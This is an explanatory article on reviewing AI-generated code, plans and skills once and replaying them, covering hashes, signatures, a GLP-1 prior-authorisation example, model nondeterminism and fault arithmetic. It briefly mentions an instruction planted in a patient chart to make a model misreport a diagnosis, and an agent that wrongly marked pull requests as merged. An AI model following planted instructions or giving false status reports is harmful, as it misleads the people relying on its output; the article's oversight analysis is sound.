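# Freezing AI-generated programs, plans and policies for reuse: what one review can secure and where it fails

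## Artifacts that an AI system writes once and people use many times

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can handle a recurring task by working through every case afresh or by writing a procedure once, which people then review, store and run on each later case. Insurers, accountants and IT departments often face this choice because they handle many similar cases. The choice matters for oversight because a person can read forty lines of code before anyone relies on them, but few organisations can pay someone to check ten thousand separate answers. It is harder to say how much that one review is worth months later, on cases the reviewer never saw.

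Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, give a small example of the second way. They took a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, filed by US airports between 1990 and 2002, and asked which five species had caused the most costly damage. The model received only a description of the columns, about 4 kilobytes long, and returned a few lines of JavaScript that add up the costs for each species and sort the totals. On the real data, the code ranked Canada geese first, with $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The user can read the code, notice for instance that it counts an empty cost field as zero, and keep it. When the next year's reports arrive in the same layout, the user can run the same code to get the new ranking without a model.

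A good deal of model-written code is never reused. Pawlak and colleagues cite an accounting of one developer's eight months of work with AI coding tools, in which about a quarter of the code ran once and was never saved.

Programmers can reasonably throw generated code away if the specification is unambiguous and each new version is checked. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a model inside its compiler, the tool that turns what a programmer writes into something a machine can run. The programmer keeps the specification and can have the model write the code again at any time. This works because the language requires an unambiguous specification and other parts of the compiler check the model's output. Most requests to a model are less precise. The question about bird strikes doesn't specify how to handle an empty cost field, so the model picked a way when it wrote the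 code. Anyone who discards that code and asks again may get code that handles the field differently, and may not notice.

### Artifacts, and what it means to freeze one

Here, an *artifact* is a program, plan, policy or written procedure that a model produced and that people can store and reuse. The term comes from software security, where it has a broader meaning. SLSA is a framework for protecting software on its way from author to user, and its glossary, *Terminology*, applies the word to any "immutable blob of data", such as a file or a firmware image.

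To *freeze* an artifact is to store one exact version of it and allow no change without a new approval. To *replay* it is to run that version again on new inputs, without having a model rewrite it. To *regenerate* is to have a model produce a new artifact for each task or run. The bird-strike code is not frozen if any colleague can edit it in its shared folder.

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out, like the bird-strike code. A plan is a list of steps towards a goal, such as fetching this month's invoices, totalling them by supplier and sending the totals to the accounts department. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for AI systems, describes plans as typically lasting one session and needing further interpretation before anything can run. But a plan can be turned into a fixed program. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), one call to a model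 yields a structured plan built from a registry of predefined steps, and ordinary software turns the plan into a Python program that runs without calling the model again. The same request may yield a different valid plan on another day, so someone who wants the same steps next month has to keep the plan, not just the request.

A policy is a rule for what is allowed, such as "This assistant may read customer records but may send email only to addresses inside the company." Other software checks actions against it and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Machine-learning researchers also use "policy" to mean the mapping from what a system observes to what it does next, and Jiang and colleagues use it in that sense.

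### Models, agents and skills

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Software picks one fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same request can produce different text. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop: the model requests an action, receives the result and continues until the task is done or something stops it. Each request, such as for a web search or a change to a file, is a *tool call*. The model writes the request in a set format, and conventional software carries it out. A policy can be applied to the request before the software acts on it.

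A *skill* is a stored procedure for an agent. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the most common format, a folder with a text file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. According to the format's public documentation, Agent Skills, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At start-up, the agent has only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running scripts or opening other files as needed. Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF forms, contains a ready-made Python script that extracts the form fields. The model can run this script without reading it.

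AI systems can also write skills. Anthropic advises users to have its model Claude write its successful approaches into a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other software can call it. In a program, all four can be code. When the skill is a SKILL.md file of plain prose, the model judges at each use whether the skill applies and what the text requires. Approving a skill that is mostly script is therefore quite different from approving one that is mostly prose, even if both have the same folder structure.

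### Hashes, signatures and dependencies

Someone who approves an artifact needs a reliable way to recognise it later. A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, and changing a single character of a program gives a completely different digest. *Hash Functions*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, lists three things that should be infeasible with an approved function: finding two inputs with the same digest, finding an input that produces a given digest, and finding a second input with the same digest as a specified first input.

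The last property protects against somebody who swaps the file after the review. The first matters when the reviewer does not trust the author. An author who can build a harmless program and a harmful one with the same digest could submit the harmless one for approval and run the other. SHA-256 has held up well against this kind of attack. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the best published attack, which finds such pairs only for a version reduced to 37 of the function's 64 steps. The previous record of 31 steps had stood for more than a decade.

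A digest identifies a file but not the person who approved it. People use a *digital signature* to identify that person. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer applies a private key, usually to the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature is evidence that the data have not changed since signing and that the holder of the private key signed them. It is not evidence that the program works or that the signer read it. If somebody steals the key, the signature can no longer be trusted.

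The cryptography behind signatures can also become less secure over time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The companies are withholding the details. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain keys that use ECDSA P-256. ECDSA is one of the three signature methods in the NIST standard. Chrome's announcement does not mention the discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", and NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Still, an organisation that expects an approval to remain valid for years should be able to sign it again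 with another method.

A *software dependency* is other software that a program loads or calls to do part of its work, such as a library for reading PDF files. SLSA counts the supply chains of an artifact's dependencies as part of the artifact's supply chain. This makes sense because the digest of a program file does not cover a library stored elsewhere, so the library can change while the digest stays the same.

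### Prior authorisation for GLP-1 drugs

An example from health insurance has all of these pieces. GLP-1 drugs are medicines for type 2 diabetes and obesity, and many are expensive. US insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must agree that the drug is medically necessary before they will pay for it. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a model writes business software once and then takes no part in running it. An appendix to the paper prints a workflow for the prior authorisation decision, made up of a written specification and the code generated from it.

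The program starts from a text summary of the patient's chart. Its first step is a *bounded model call*, which is a call to a model from inside a frozen program, with the prompt, the trigger and the output format fixed in advance. The model reads the summary and fills in four fields:

- whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes;
- the current A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months;
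- the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres;
- whether *step therapy* has failed, meaning that the patient has already tried the treatment the insurer wants first, without success.

If the A1C value does not lie between 3 and 20, the program sends the case to a person. Otherwise it applies fixed rules, in this order:

1. If the patient has a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, approve.
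2. If not, but the BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed, approve.
3. In every other case, deny.

The program then logs the decision with the version number of the rules. If a patient without diabetes has a BMI of 34 and has tried no earlier treatment, the program denies the request on every run, and an auditor can identify the line that caused the denial.

The printed code also departs from its specification, which requires a plausibility check that the BMI is above 10 and below 100. The code checks the A1C instead. Suppose the model misreads a BMI of 27.4 as 274 for a patient without diabetes whose step therapy has failed. The specified check would catch the error, but the code treats 274 as "at least 30" and approves the drug. The code also skips the A1C check when the chart yields no A1C value, which leaves no plausibility check at all. This code is an illustration in a research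 paper, not an insurer's live system, but the mistake is an ordinary one. Both checks look sensible, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the code with the specification.

### Frozen weights and saved answers

Freezing a model, as opposed to a program it writes, means fixing its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A model with frozen weights can still write a different program each time somebody asks. Trooskens and colleagues note from earlier studies that outputs vary from run to run even when the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, is zero.

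A program's results can also change when its code does not. The three approval rules stay the same whichever model the insurer uses, but in the chart-reading step a new model may extract different facts from the same chart. An insurer that freezes the program therefore has to make a separate decision about the model it calls.

*Caching* stores the answer to one question and returns it when the question recurs. "Canada geese" is the right answer for the table of 1990 to 2002, but a cache that matched only the wording of the question would return it for any later year too. The frozen code instead computes the ranking from whichever table it receives. Similarly, a saved approval applies to one patient, while the saved rules will also apply to patients who fall ill after the review.

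### What a lasting approval has to cover

When a reviewer approves the prior-authorisation program for a year of use, the approval covers a specific version, range of inputs, environment, set of permissions and purpose. For the approval to still mean the same thing at the end of the year, someone must be able to answer five questions.

1. Does the fixed text settle what the program will do, when a model still reads the chart?
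2. Did the reviewers find the faults, including one as quiet as the missing BMI check?
3. Is the program that runs today the one they reviewed, down to its libraries?
4. Are the surroundings still as they were, from the insurer's coverage terms to the layout of the charts?
5. Is the insurer using the program for the purpose the reviewers approved, or has someone started to run requests for a different drug through it?

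## What is fixed and what still varies when an artifact is replayed

The less work a stored text leaves to a model, the more it determines what happens on later runs. The model's share of the work ranges from none in a program that never calls one to almost all in a SKILL.md file written in plain prose. The table shows four ways an insurer could store its prior-authorisation procedure, starting with the one that leaves the least to a model.

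| Design | What the insurer stores | What a model does on each request |
|---|---|---|
| Code with no model calls | Rules that run on a form with boxes for diagnosis, BMI and earlier treatment | Nothing |
| Fixed code with bounded model calls | The same rules, plus a fixed prompt for reading the chart | Fills in four fields |
| A stored plan that a model adapts | Steps such as "find the BMI, look for earlier treatments, compare with the coverage terms" | Turns the steps into actions for this patient |
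| A fixed text that a model reads | A SKILL.md file that describes the coverage policy | Works out the steps, carries them out and reaches a decision |

### Code with no model calls

If a program calls no model, uses no random numbers and reads nothing but its input, the same input always gives the same output. A reviewer can pick any input, including one that nobody has sent yet, and trace it through the code to the result. Anyone who repeats the tests on last year's cases will get the same results.

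Pawlak and colleagues call this kind of stored program a formula, and they require each formula to name the data it needs. The bird-strike formula names two columns, and the software checks that both exist before running it. In their harder example, a wealth manager receives statements from many banks. An administrator loads one sample statement, a model writes an extraction program, and the administrator points out mistakes in plain language. A difficult layout takes two to four requests. The program then reads every statement from that bank without a model until the bank changes its layout.

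A reviewer can check, for instance, that such a program tells holdings from subtotals by the structure of the line, such as the presence of a security code, and never by keyword, because "total" also occurs in the company name TotalEnergies. The wealth manager also checks the extracted data. Software compares each holding's value with its quantity times its price, and a person compares the sum for each account with the total on the statement. Pawlak and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the extractors.

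Fixed code can still give different answers if it fetches data from outside. One such formula looks for French companies whose roofs could carry solar panels, and it queries a government register of companies and map services on every run. A reviewer can tell how the program will handle the register's response, but not what that response will be.

In a narrower option, the model fills in a short specification (group by species, add up the costs, sort, keep five) instead of writing code, and a function that the developers wrote once carries it out. The reviewer has only a few settings to read, and the function can do only what its developers provided for.

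Trooskens and colleagues put more effort into testing the code before anyone stores it. Their model writes only short functions of 20 to 50 lines, which go into ready-made templates. Each program then has to pass four stages:

1. Security: tools examine the code without running it and look for known weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or openings for an attacker to insert database commands.
2. Syntax: other tools check that the code is well formed and that its data types match.
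3. Execution: the program runs on test inputs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from real systems.
4. Accuracy: software compares the program's outputs with known correct answers.

If a program fails a stage, the model gets the errors and tries again.

Writing a program costs more than answering one request, so the cost pays off only with repetition. Trooskens and colleagues measure cost in tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers charge. If writing the program takes G tokens, answering one request directly takes r tokens, and one run of the stored program takes c tokens, the break-even number of runs is

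n* = G / (r − c).

In the test, generating the program took 9,600 tokens and running it took none, while the direct method used 552 tokens per run. The program therefore uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 runs, and at 1,000 runs the direct method uses 57 times as many. The closer a program's token use per run is to the direct method's, the more runs it takes to save tokens overall.

The formula omits the cost of review. At the paper's prices, a direct call costs about 2.15 cents, so a $100 review adds about 4,650 runs to the break-even point. That hardly matters to a company with a million transactions a month, but a stored program for a monthly report needs a justification other than cost.

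In the test, the method succeeded on 384 of 400 function-calling tasks, in which a system has to pick the right function for a request in ordinary language and fill in its parameters. The other 16 programs ran without errors but gave wrong values, and the accuracy stage caught them. Trooskens and colleagues report that the programs that passed were then 100% reliable. This is partly true by construction, because the stage lets through only programs whose outputs match the known answers, and these programs always give the same answer to the same input. The figure is weak evidence of reliability on inputs for which nobody has the answer. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company that builds such systems, so an independent replication would be valuable.

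The security check caught 15 of 20 samples with known vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless programs. The generated code had an average cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. So although the program's text determines its behaviour, a reviewer has about three times as many paths to follow.

### Fixed code with bounded model calls

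Many tasks include input that a program can't read by fixed rules. Trooskens and colleagues also ran tests on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, many of them badly scanned. Regular expressions, which match text by its form, found only 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number and the total. Fixed code that called a model for each extraction step found 80.0%, the same share as the model handling the whole invoice. The fixed code did somewhat better on individual invoice lines, with 80.4% against 74.5%. Fixing the code around the model therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, but one key field in five was still wrong. A format check can catch some errors, such as a missing amount, but not a wrong amount that looks plausible.

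How much a reviewer can know depends on how narrow the model's output is. In the prior-authorisation program, the model returns two yes-or-no values and two numbers. The reviewer can follow every combination through the rules and establish that the program will approve, deny or pass the case to a person, whatever the chart contains. Someone who plants an instruction in a chart might get the model to report a diagnosis that isn't there, but can't get the program to email the chart to a stranger. The reviewer can't learn from the code how often the model misreads a BMI, and would have to test it on real charts. If the model instead returned free text for a second model to read, nobody could list all the possible outputs.

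*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of this kind of control. An expert writes the workflow as code, and the model handles set subtasks but never chooses the next step. The system was tested on 1,000 requests for travel plans, each with requirements such as a budget and common-sense rules such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. It met every requirement in 35.56% of cases, compared with 18.00% for the best earlier system, a team of cooperating agents called ATLAS, using the same model. An ordinary agent broke the restaurant rule 156 times and ATLAS broke it 20 times. The fixed workflow never broke it, because its code removes previously used restaurants from the options before the model chooses.

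Most of the fixed workflow's advantage came from enforcing the rules in code, rather than from the expert having written down more of them. When Qiu and colleagues gave the other systems the same rules as text and reran 100 of the tasks, the best of them scored 24.5 on the rules and requirements that each plan satisfied, while the fixed workflow scored 37.2. However, the code guarantees only the rules it checks, and the workflow had fewer checks for the requirements that travellers stated themselves, such as the budget. It violated those requirements 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS.

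The same researchers, who work at Alibaba, describe a workflow that diagnoses Java servers that run out of memory. One step copies the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server. The code blocks that step until the server has stopped receiving customer traffic. Before they added this condition, about six incidents a quarter involved copying memory from a server in live use, and afterwards there were none. A reviewer can confirm the safeguard by reading one condition, without knowing anything about the model.

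### Moving steps from prose into code

A procedure often starts as prose and becomes code later. Haldar, a blogger who writes about agents, had a skill that searched his old posts every day, chose one worth sharing again and drafted a LinkedIn post about it. After many runs, he gave the skill and the records of those runs to a strong model, which turned the skill into a Python program with two model calls, one to choose the post and one to write the draft. The program used 94% fewer tokens and took 87% less time, and he judged the quality to be about the same. He reads every draft before posting, so a mistake does little harm.

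*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) automates this step. The system reads records of earlier runs and classifies each value in the procedure as a constant, a user input, a copy of an earlier result, a calculation from an earlier result, or a decision for the model. A reviewer would do well to ask for such a list, because it shows where behaviour can still vary. In a simulated set of apps, the system cut a procedure for requesting money from 34 calls to 11, and the compiled program passed 15 of 21 tests. When a case needed a branch that no record contained, the program escalated the case without acting. The system refused to compile another procedure because the records did not settle how to carry out an irreversible step.

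Records of real runs matter a good deal when a model compiles skills into programs. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had a model do this without a record of any run. On 10 of 84 tasks a program gave a wrong answer with no error message, and on 32 others a program visibly failed. They then gave the model a record of one completed run and replayed each new program in a clean sandbox before storing it. Repeat runs used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, with similar scores.

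A stored program is fixed only as long as it works. If it fails on a later request, the software hands that step back to the model, which can consult the original skill and finish the step in its own way. Whoever approved the program has not seen what the model will do then.

### Stored plans that a model adapts

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a system called AgentRR in *Get Experience from Practice*. The system first records what a person or an agent does to complete a task, along with the state of the screen or application at each step. It then summarises one or more recordings into an "experience", which an agent replays on a new task.

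The summary exists at more than one level. A low-level experience is a script of exact clicks or calls with blanks for the values that change, and it works only if the application still looks the same. A high-level experience describes the task in general terms, which a model turns into actions. The system uses the script when the surroundings match the recording and the description otherwise. A reviewer who has read the script therefore knows what will happen while the script applies, but only what the *check functions* rule out once the system switches to the description.

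A check function tests an action during replay and can block it. Feng and colleagues describe four kinds:

- checks on the order of steps, so that an agent can't pay before the user confirms;
- checks on preconditions, so that it fills in a field only after the fields on which that one depends;
- checks on values, so that what it enters matches the user's task;
- checks on conditions that must hold throughout, such as the right number of repetitions in a loop.

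Feng and colleagues treat these functions as the trusted computing base, the small part of a system on which its safety rests. This is attractive for oversight because a person can audit a few short checks more easily than a model. However, the checks stop only what somebody thought to forbid, and a check may be a sentence that a model interprets, so what it blocks can vary too. Checks can also be stricter than necessary. In the one case study, which involves an online form, a check blocked the agent from entering the date after the gate because no recording showed that order, although the form allowed it. They give no success rates.

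Other systems store plans mainly to save money and time. In *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025), a small model reduces each request to a keyword for its purpose, such as "mean calculation" for a request to average the numbers in a document. If the store has a plan under exactly that keyword, a small, cheap model adapts it to the new request. If not, a large model plans from scratch. When the task succeeds, software strips the names and figures from the plan and stores the rest as a template.

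Reusing plans cut costs by an average of 50.31% across the benchmarks and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of using the large model every time. On 100 questions about company finances, it also cut the time by 27.28%. These results depend on strict matching. With exact keywords, the system reused a plan for 46% of the finance questions and answered 85.5% correctly. Also accepting keywords that were only 60% similar raised reuse to 64% and halved the cost, but accuracy fell to 77%. A badly matched plan leads to a wrong answer on these questions, but it could do far more harm if the plan moved money.

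*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) leaves less of the adaptation to a model. Its system for phone assistants, AgentReuse, classifies a request such as "Book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow" as a booking, removes the two cities and the date, and compares the remaining text with earlier booking requests. If the similarity score is at least 0.75, it reuses the earlier plan with the new cities and date. The plan is a list of steps, such as looking up the date, checking the weather, finding flights and trains, and comparing prices. Each step is listed with its tool, its inputs and the steps that must come before it. The system uses a model only at the end, to recommend a trip.

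AgentReuse recognised reusable plans with an F1 score of 0.9718, where 1 would mean no missed matches and no false ones. In 93 of 100 trials (20 requests, five trials each), the stored plan led to the same response as a new one. Li and colleagues also calculate a 93.12% cut in planning time, but that figure depends heavily on the test data. Their counts imply that about 2,590 of the 2,644 requests could use an earlier plan. Elsewhere they estimate that only about 30% of requests to such assistants are identical or similar to an earlier one, and at that share the saving could not exceed 30%.

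A reviewer can read every step of an AgentReuse plan, in order. In Agentic Plan Caching, the reviewer sees only a template, and a small model writes the actual plan later. In both systems, the stored plan doesn't show which requests will trigger it. If the system matches exact keywords, the triggering requests depend on the model that picks the keyword. If it uses similarity scores, nobody can list the matching requests in advance. A review of the plan therefore has to include the matching software.

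### Fixed texts that a model reads

A reviewer of a prose skill can determine what instructions the file contains, what its scripts do and which permissions other software will enforce. But the model generates the actions, and it may skip or misinterpret an instruction.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkVM*, ran skills with eight models and three harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages what it reads. Across all models, the skill made the result worse on 15% of tasks. The share was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, and 25% for the much weaker Qwen3-30B. One skill for making slides recommends a particular code library. Two strong models scored 100 with this skill. A small model, devstral-small, mistook the library for a command it could type and kept issuing commands that failed. Without the skill, it chose another library and scored 95.

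The harness can matter as much as the model. With the same skill, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 on a scheduling task in a minimal harness and 0 in another harness, OpenCode. OpenCode adds long tool descriptions to the prompt, and with the longer prompt the model made a formatting error that left its output unreadable.

### The same file with a new model

Suppose the insurer stores its coverage policy as a SKILL.md file, tests and approves it in January, and records the file's digest. In June it replaces the model. The digest still matches because the file hasn't changed, but is the skill still frozen when a different model interprets it?

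Some researchers would see little risk in running a frozen skill on a different model. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a customer-support case study, counts it as a strength that skills run unchanged on any capable harness and that "a model upgrade is just a harness change". Results from two other papers support this view. In *SkillCraft* (2026), skills written by Claude succeeded on all eight hard test tasks with each of four models. In *From LoRA to Language* (2026), one unchanged document raised three models' success rates on a set of household tasks in a text game from 25%, 5% and 2% to 61%, 55% and 66%, respectively.

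But the skills in *SkillCraft* are procedures that an agent calls with defined parameters, which makes them closer to code than to prose. In the text game, part of the gain came from teaching two of the models to write valid commands. In *SkillSmith* (2026), one unchanged skill led to pass rates of 78.6%, 23.2% and 66.1% with three models on the same tasks. The skill helped all three, which *SkillSmith* takes as a sign that it transfers well. But an insurer that had approved the skill because of the 78.6% would have relied on a pass rate that the other two models did not reach. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when a skill written with one agent is safe and useful with another.

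Two models can each get 65% of cases right but fail on different ones. If an insurer switches from one to the other, patients it approved in May might be refused in June.

Freezing the file does not freeze the procedure that the insurer tested, which consisted of the file, the model and the harness together. How much of the approval still holds depends on the evidence it was based on. If a reviewer read the file and found no instruction to send records outside the company, that finding is still true. The limits that other software places on the agent also still apply. The test results no longer apply, because they came from the old model.

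A new version of Python can also change what a program does, but Python has a published definition of what each statement does, and a reviewer can look up what changed. There is no such definition for the sentence "Check that the patient has tried another treatment first." If a patient gave up a treatment after two weeks, one model may count it as tried and the next may not.

The insurer should therefore record the model and the harness next to the digest, and repeat the affected tests when either changes. Code without model calls needs no new tests when a model changes, and a program with bounded calls needs them mainly for those calls. Fixed code can also reduce how much a model change affects performance. When Qiu and colleagues moved their travel planner from Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its success rate rose from 35.56% to 40.00%. With the same change, the rate for ATLAS, whose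 agents work from prompts, rose from 18% to 35%.

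## The argument for reviewing once, and how its errors differ from those of regeneration

An insurer that has turned its coverage rules into code can pay a pharmacist and a programmer to go through them once, and then run the code on thousands of requests. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The fixed content of the artifact settles what it does on every run.
2. The review finds the serious faults in that content.
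3. What runs is what the reviewers approved.
4. The surroundings are as they were at the time of the review.
5. Every use falls within the *approval scope*: the version, inputs, environment, permissions and purpose that the approval covers.

One approval covers every run if all five hold, but not if any one fails. Each could fail for the prior-authorisation program for GLP-1 drugs. The insurer might switch to a model that reads charts differently, so the same code reaches different decisions. The reviewers might overlook the missing BMI check. A library update might change how the program handles an empty field. The insurer might lower its BMI threshold to 27 in July while the program still refuses patients at 28. Or a colleague might run growth hormone requests through rules written for GLP-1 drugs.

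If a premise is false, the program may still decide correctly, but the approval is no longer a reason to think it will. Even if each of the five premises has a 95% chance of holding a year after the review, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

### What one review buys

Suppose the insurer can pay for ten hours of review and expects 1,000 requests. If a model writes a new program for each request, the reviewers have 36 seconds per program, too little time to read it. If the insurer freezes a single program, the reviewers can spend all ten hours comparing it with the coverage terms. They can also run it on last year's cases before any patient depends on it.

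Freezing the program also helps the insurer correct mistakes. If a patient appeals and the line that caused the denial turns out to be wrong, the insurer can reproduce the error on the same chart, correct the line and rerun all earlier charts to find the other patients the error affected. Where a model reads the chart, this works only if the insurer kept the values the model returned. An insurer that regenerates could also store all 1,000 programs and reproduce each decision, but it would learn little about the other 999 from finding a fault in one.

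In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes an agent he built at the company Imprint. His colleagues post pull requests (proposed code changes) in a Slack channel for review, but they often forgot to mark the ones that had already been merged into the main code. To save reviewers' time, Larson had a model read the last ten messages, look up each pull request on GitHub and add a "merged" emoji where it applied. This usually worked, but the model sometimes marked requests that had not been merged, and then nobody looked at them.

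Larson gives no error rate, but even a low one would spoil this tool, because the emoji is useful only if people can rely on it without checking. His team changed the system so that a Python script can run such a workflow in place of the model. Engineers review each script like any other code. A script has the same tools and permissions as the model, and it can call a model for a step that needs one. The team still starts every workflow with a model and rewrites as scripts those that prove too slow or unreliable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can almost always turn the prompt into a script on the first attempt.

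The rule in this case is easy to write down, since GitHub records whether a pull request is merged. A script that misread the record would fail the same way each time, so a reviewer could catch the mistake by testing it on one merged and one unmerged request. A few correct runs of the model-run version did not show that later runs would also be correct.

### How much a model varies between identical runs

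A model's output varies even at a temperature of zero, when software always picks the most likely next token, or fragment of text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why and reports a test. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

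The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore slightly change the numbers computed for one person's request, and when two fragments are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen.

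Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that they run in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. But a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

Engineers have since been working to reduce that slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The mode was roughly 24% to 55% slower than normal, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes running everything at full speed and verifying only the requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, which works better when every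 request needs determinism.

An auditor who wants to repeat a model's answer has to preserve more than the prompt. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier text must also behave consistently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics processors, which matter most for models that reason at length before they answer. Even if a model is perfectly repeatable, a reviewer can't check its future answers in advance, because the only way to learn what it will do with a new input, such as the next patient's chart, is to run it.

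An agent's runs can diverge more, because each step depends on the steps before it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. When they repeated the whole test unchanged, an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. Their best model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt but only 49.1% on all five attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a wider gap for a GPT-5 agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% on all ten.

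Newer models may vary less, but progress has been slow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, including consistency between runs, improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

Much of this variation is harmless, though. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The final messages were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time. The order of tool calls was much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 (1 means identical), compared with 0.69 for the values the models passed to the tools. Errors were linked to differences in the choice and order of tools, but had no clear link to differences in those values, such as "Alice"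 for "alice". The models got 90.2% of runs right where the order was most stable, and 61.2% elsewhere.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose an alternative to freezing. They would let the model work differently each time and apply a fixed check to the result. Before the run, someone decides which properties of the result matter to the next step and what conditions they must meet. For a change to a program, these properties might be its tested behaviour, its new dependencies and the files it touches. Only a result that passes becomes official. Two results that agree on those properties count as equivalent, however much their code differs. Mandl and colleagues treat the method of Trooskens and colleagues, in which the model finishes its work before the program runs, as the limiting case of their own.

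This suits software development, where developers can test a result without knowing how the model produced it, but it suits coverage decisions less well. A check can confirm that the answer is "approve" or "deny" and that the BMI is plausible, but to confirm that "deny" is right it would have to apply the coverage rules itself. The exit check is also a fixed text that every run relies on, so it needs review for the same reasons a frozen program does.

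### Counting faulty runs

A worked example shows how the errors of reviewing once differ from those of regeneration. Suppose that 2% of the programs a model writes for a task are faulty, and that a faulty program gives a wrong result on every run. Suppose also that a review catches 70% of the faulty programs and that the insurer replaces those with sound ones. These figures are only illustrative, and real reviewers may catch more or fewer faults.

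If the insurer generates a new program for each of 1,000 runs and reviews none of them, it should expect 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 faulty runs. If it instead freezes one reviewed program and uses it for every run, the chance that the program is faulty is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. A faulty program would make all 1,000 runs faulty, so the expected number is 1,000 × 0.006 = 6.

Now suppose that each faulty run has a 5% chance of being noticed, and that the insurer withdraws the program as soon as somebody notices. A faulty program then lasts for 20 runs on average, and the frozen average falls to 0.006 × 20 = 0.12. In general, if a share *p* of programs is faulty, review catches a share *c* of those, and someone notices a faulty run with probability *d*, the average over *N* runs is

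p(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − d)ᴺ] / d.

| Course | Average faulty runs in 1,000 | Chance of no faulty run | Typical result if there is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate without review | 20 | Practically zero | Between 12 and 29 |
| Freeze, and nobody notices faults | 6 | 99.4% | All 1,000 |
| Freeze, and withdraw once someone notices | 0.12 | 99.4% | About 20 |

Under regeneration, an insurer that notices a fault can correct that one decision, but the next program is just as likely to be faulty. If the program is frozen, the insurer can fix the fault once for all later decisions. This accounts for most of the gap between 20 and 0.12. Better models would reduce all three averages in proportion, without changing their ranking.

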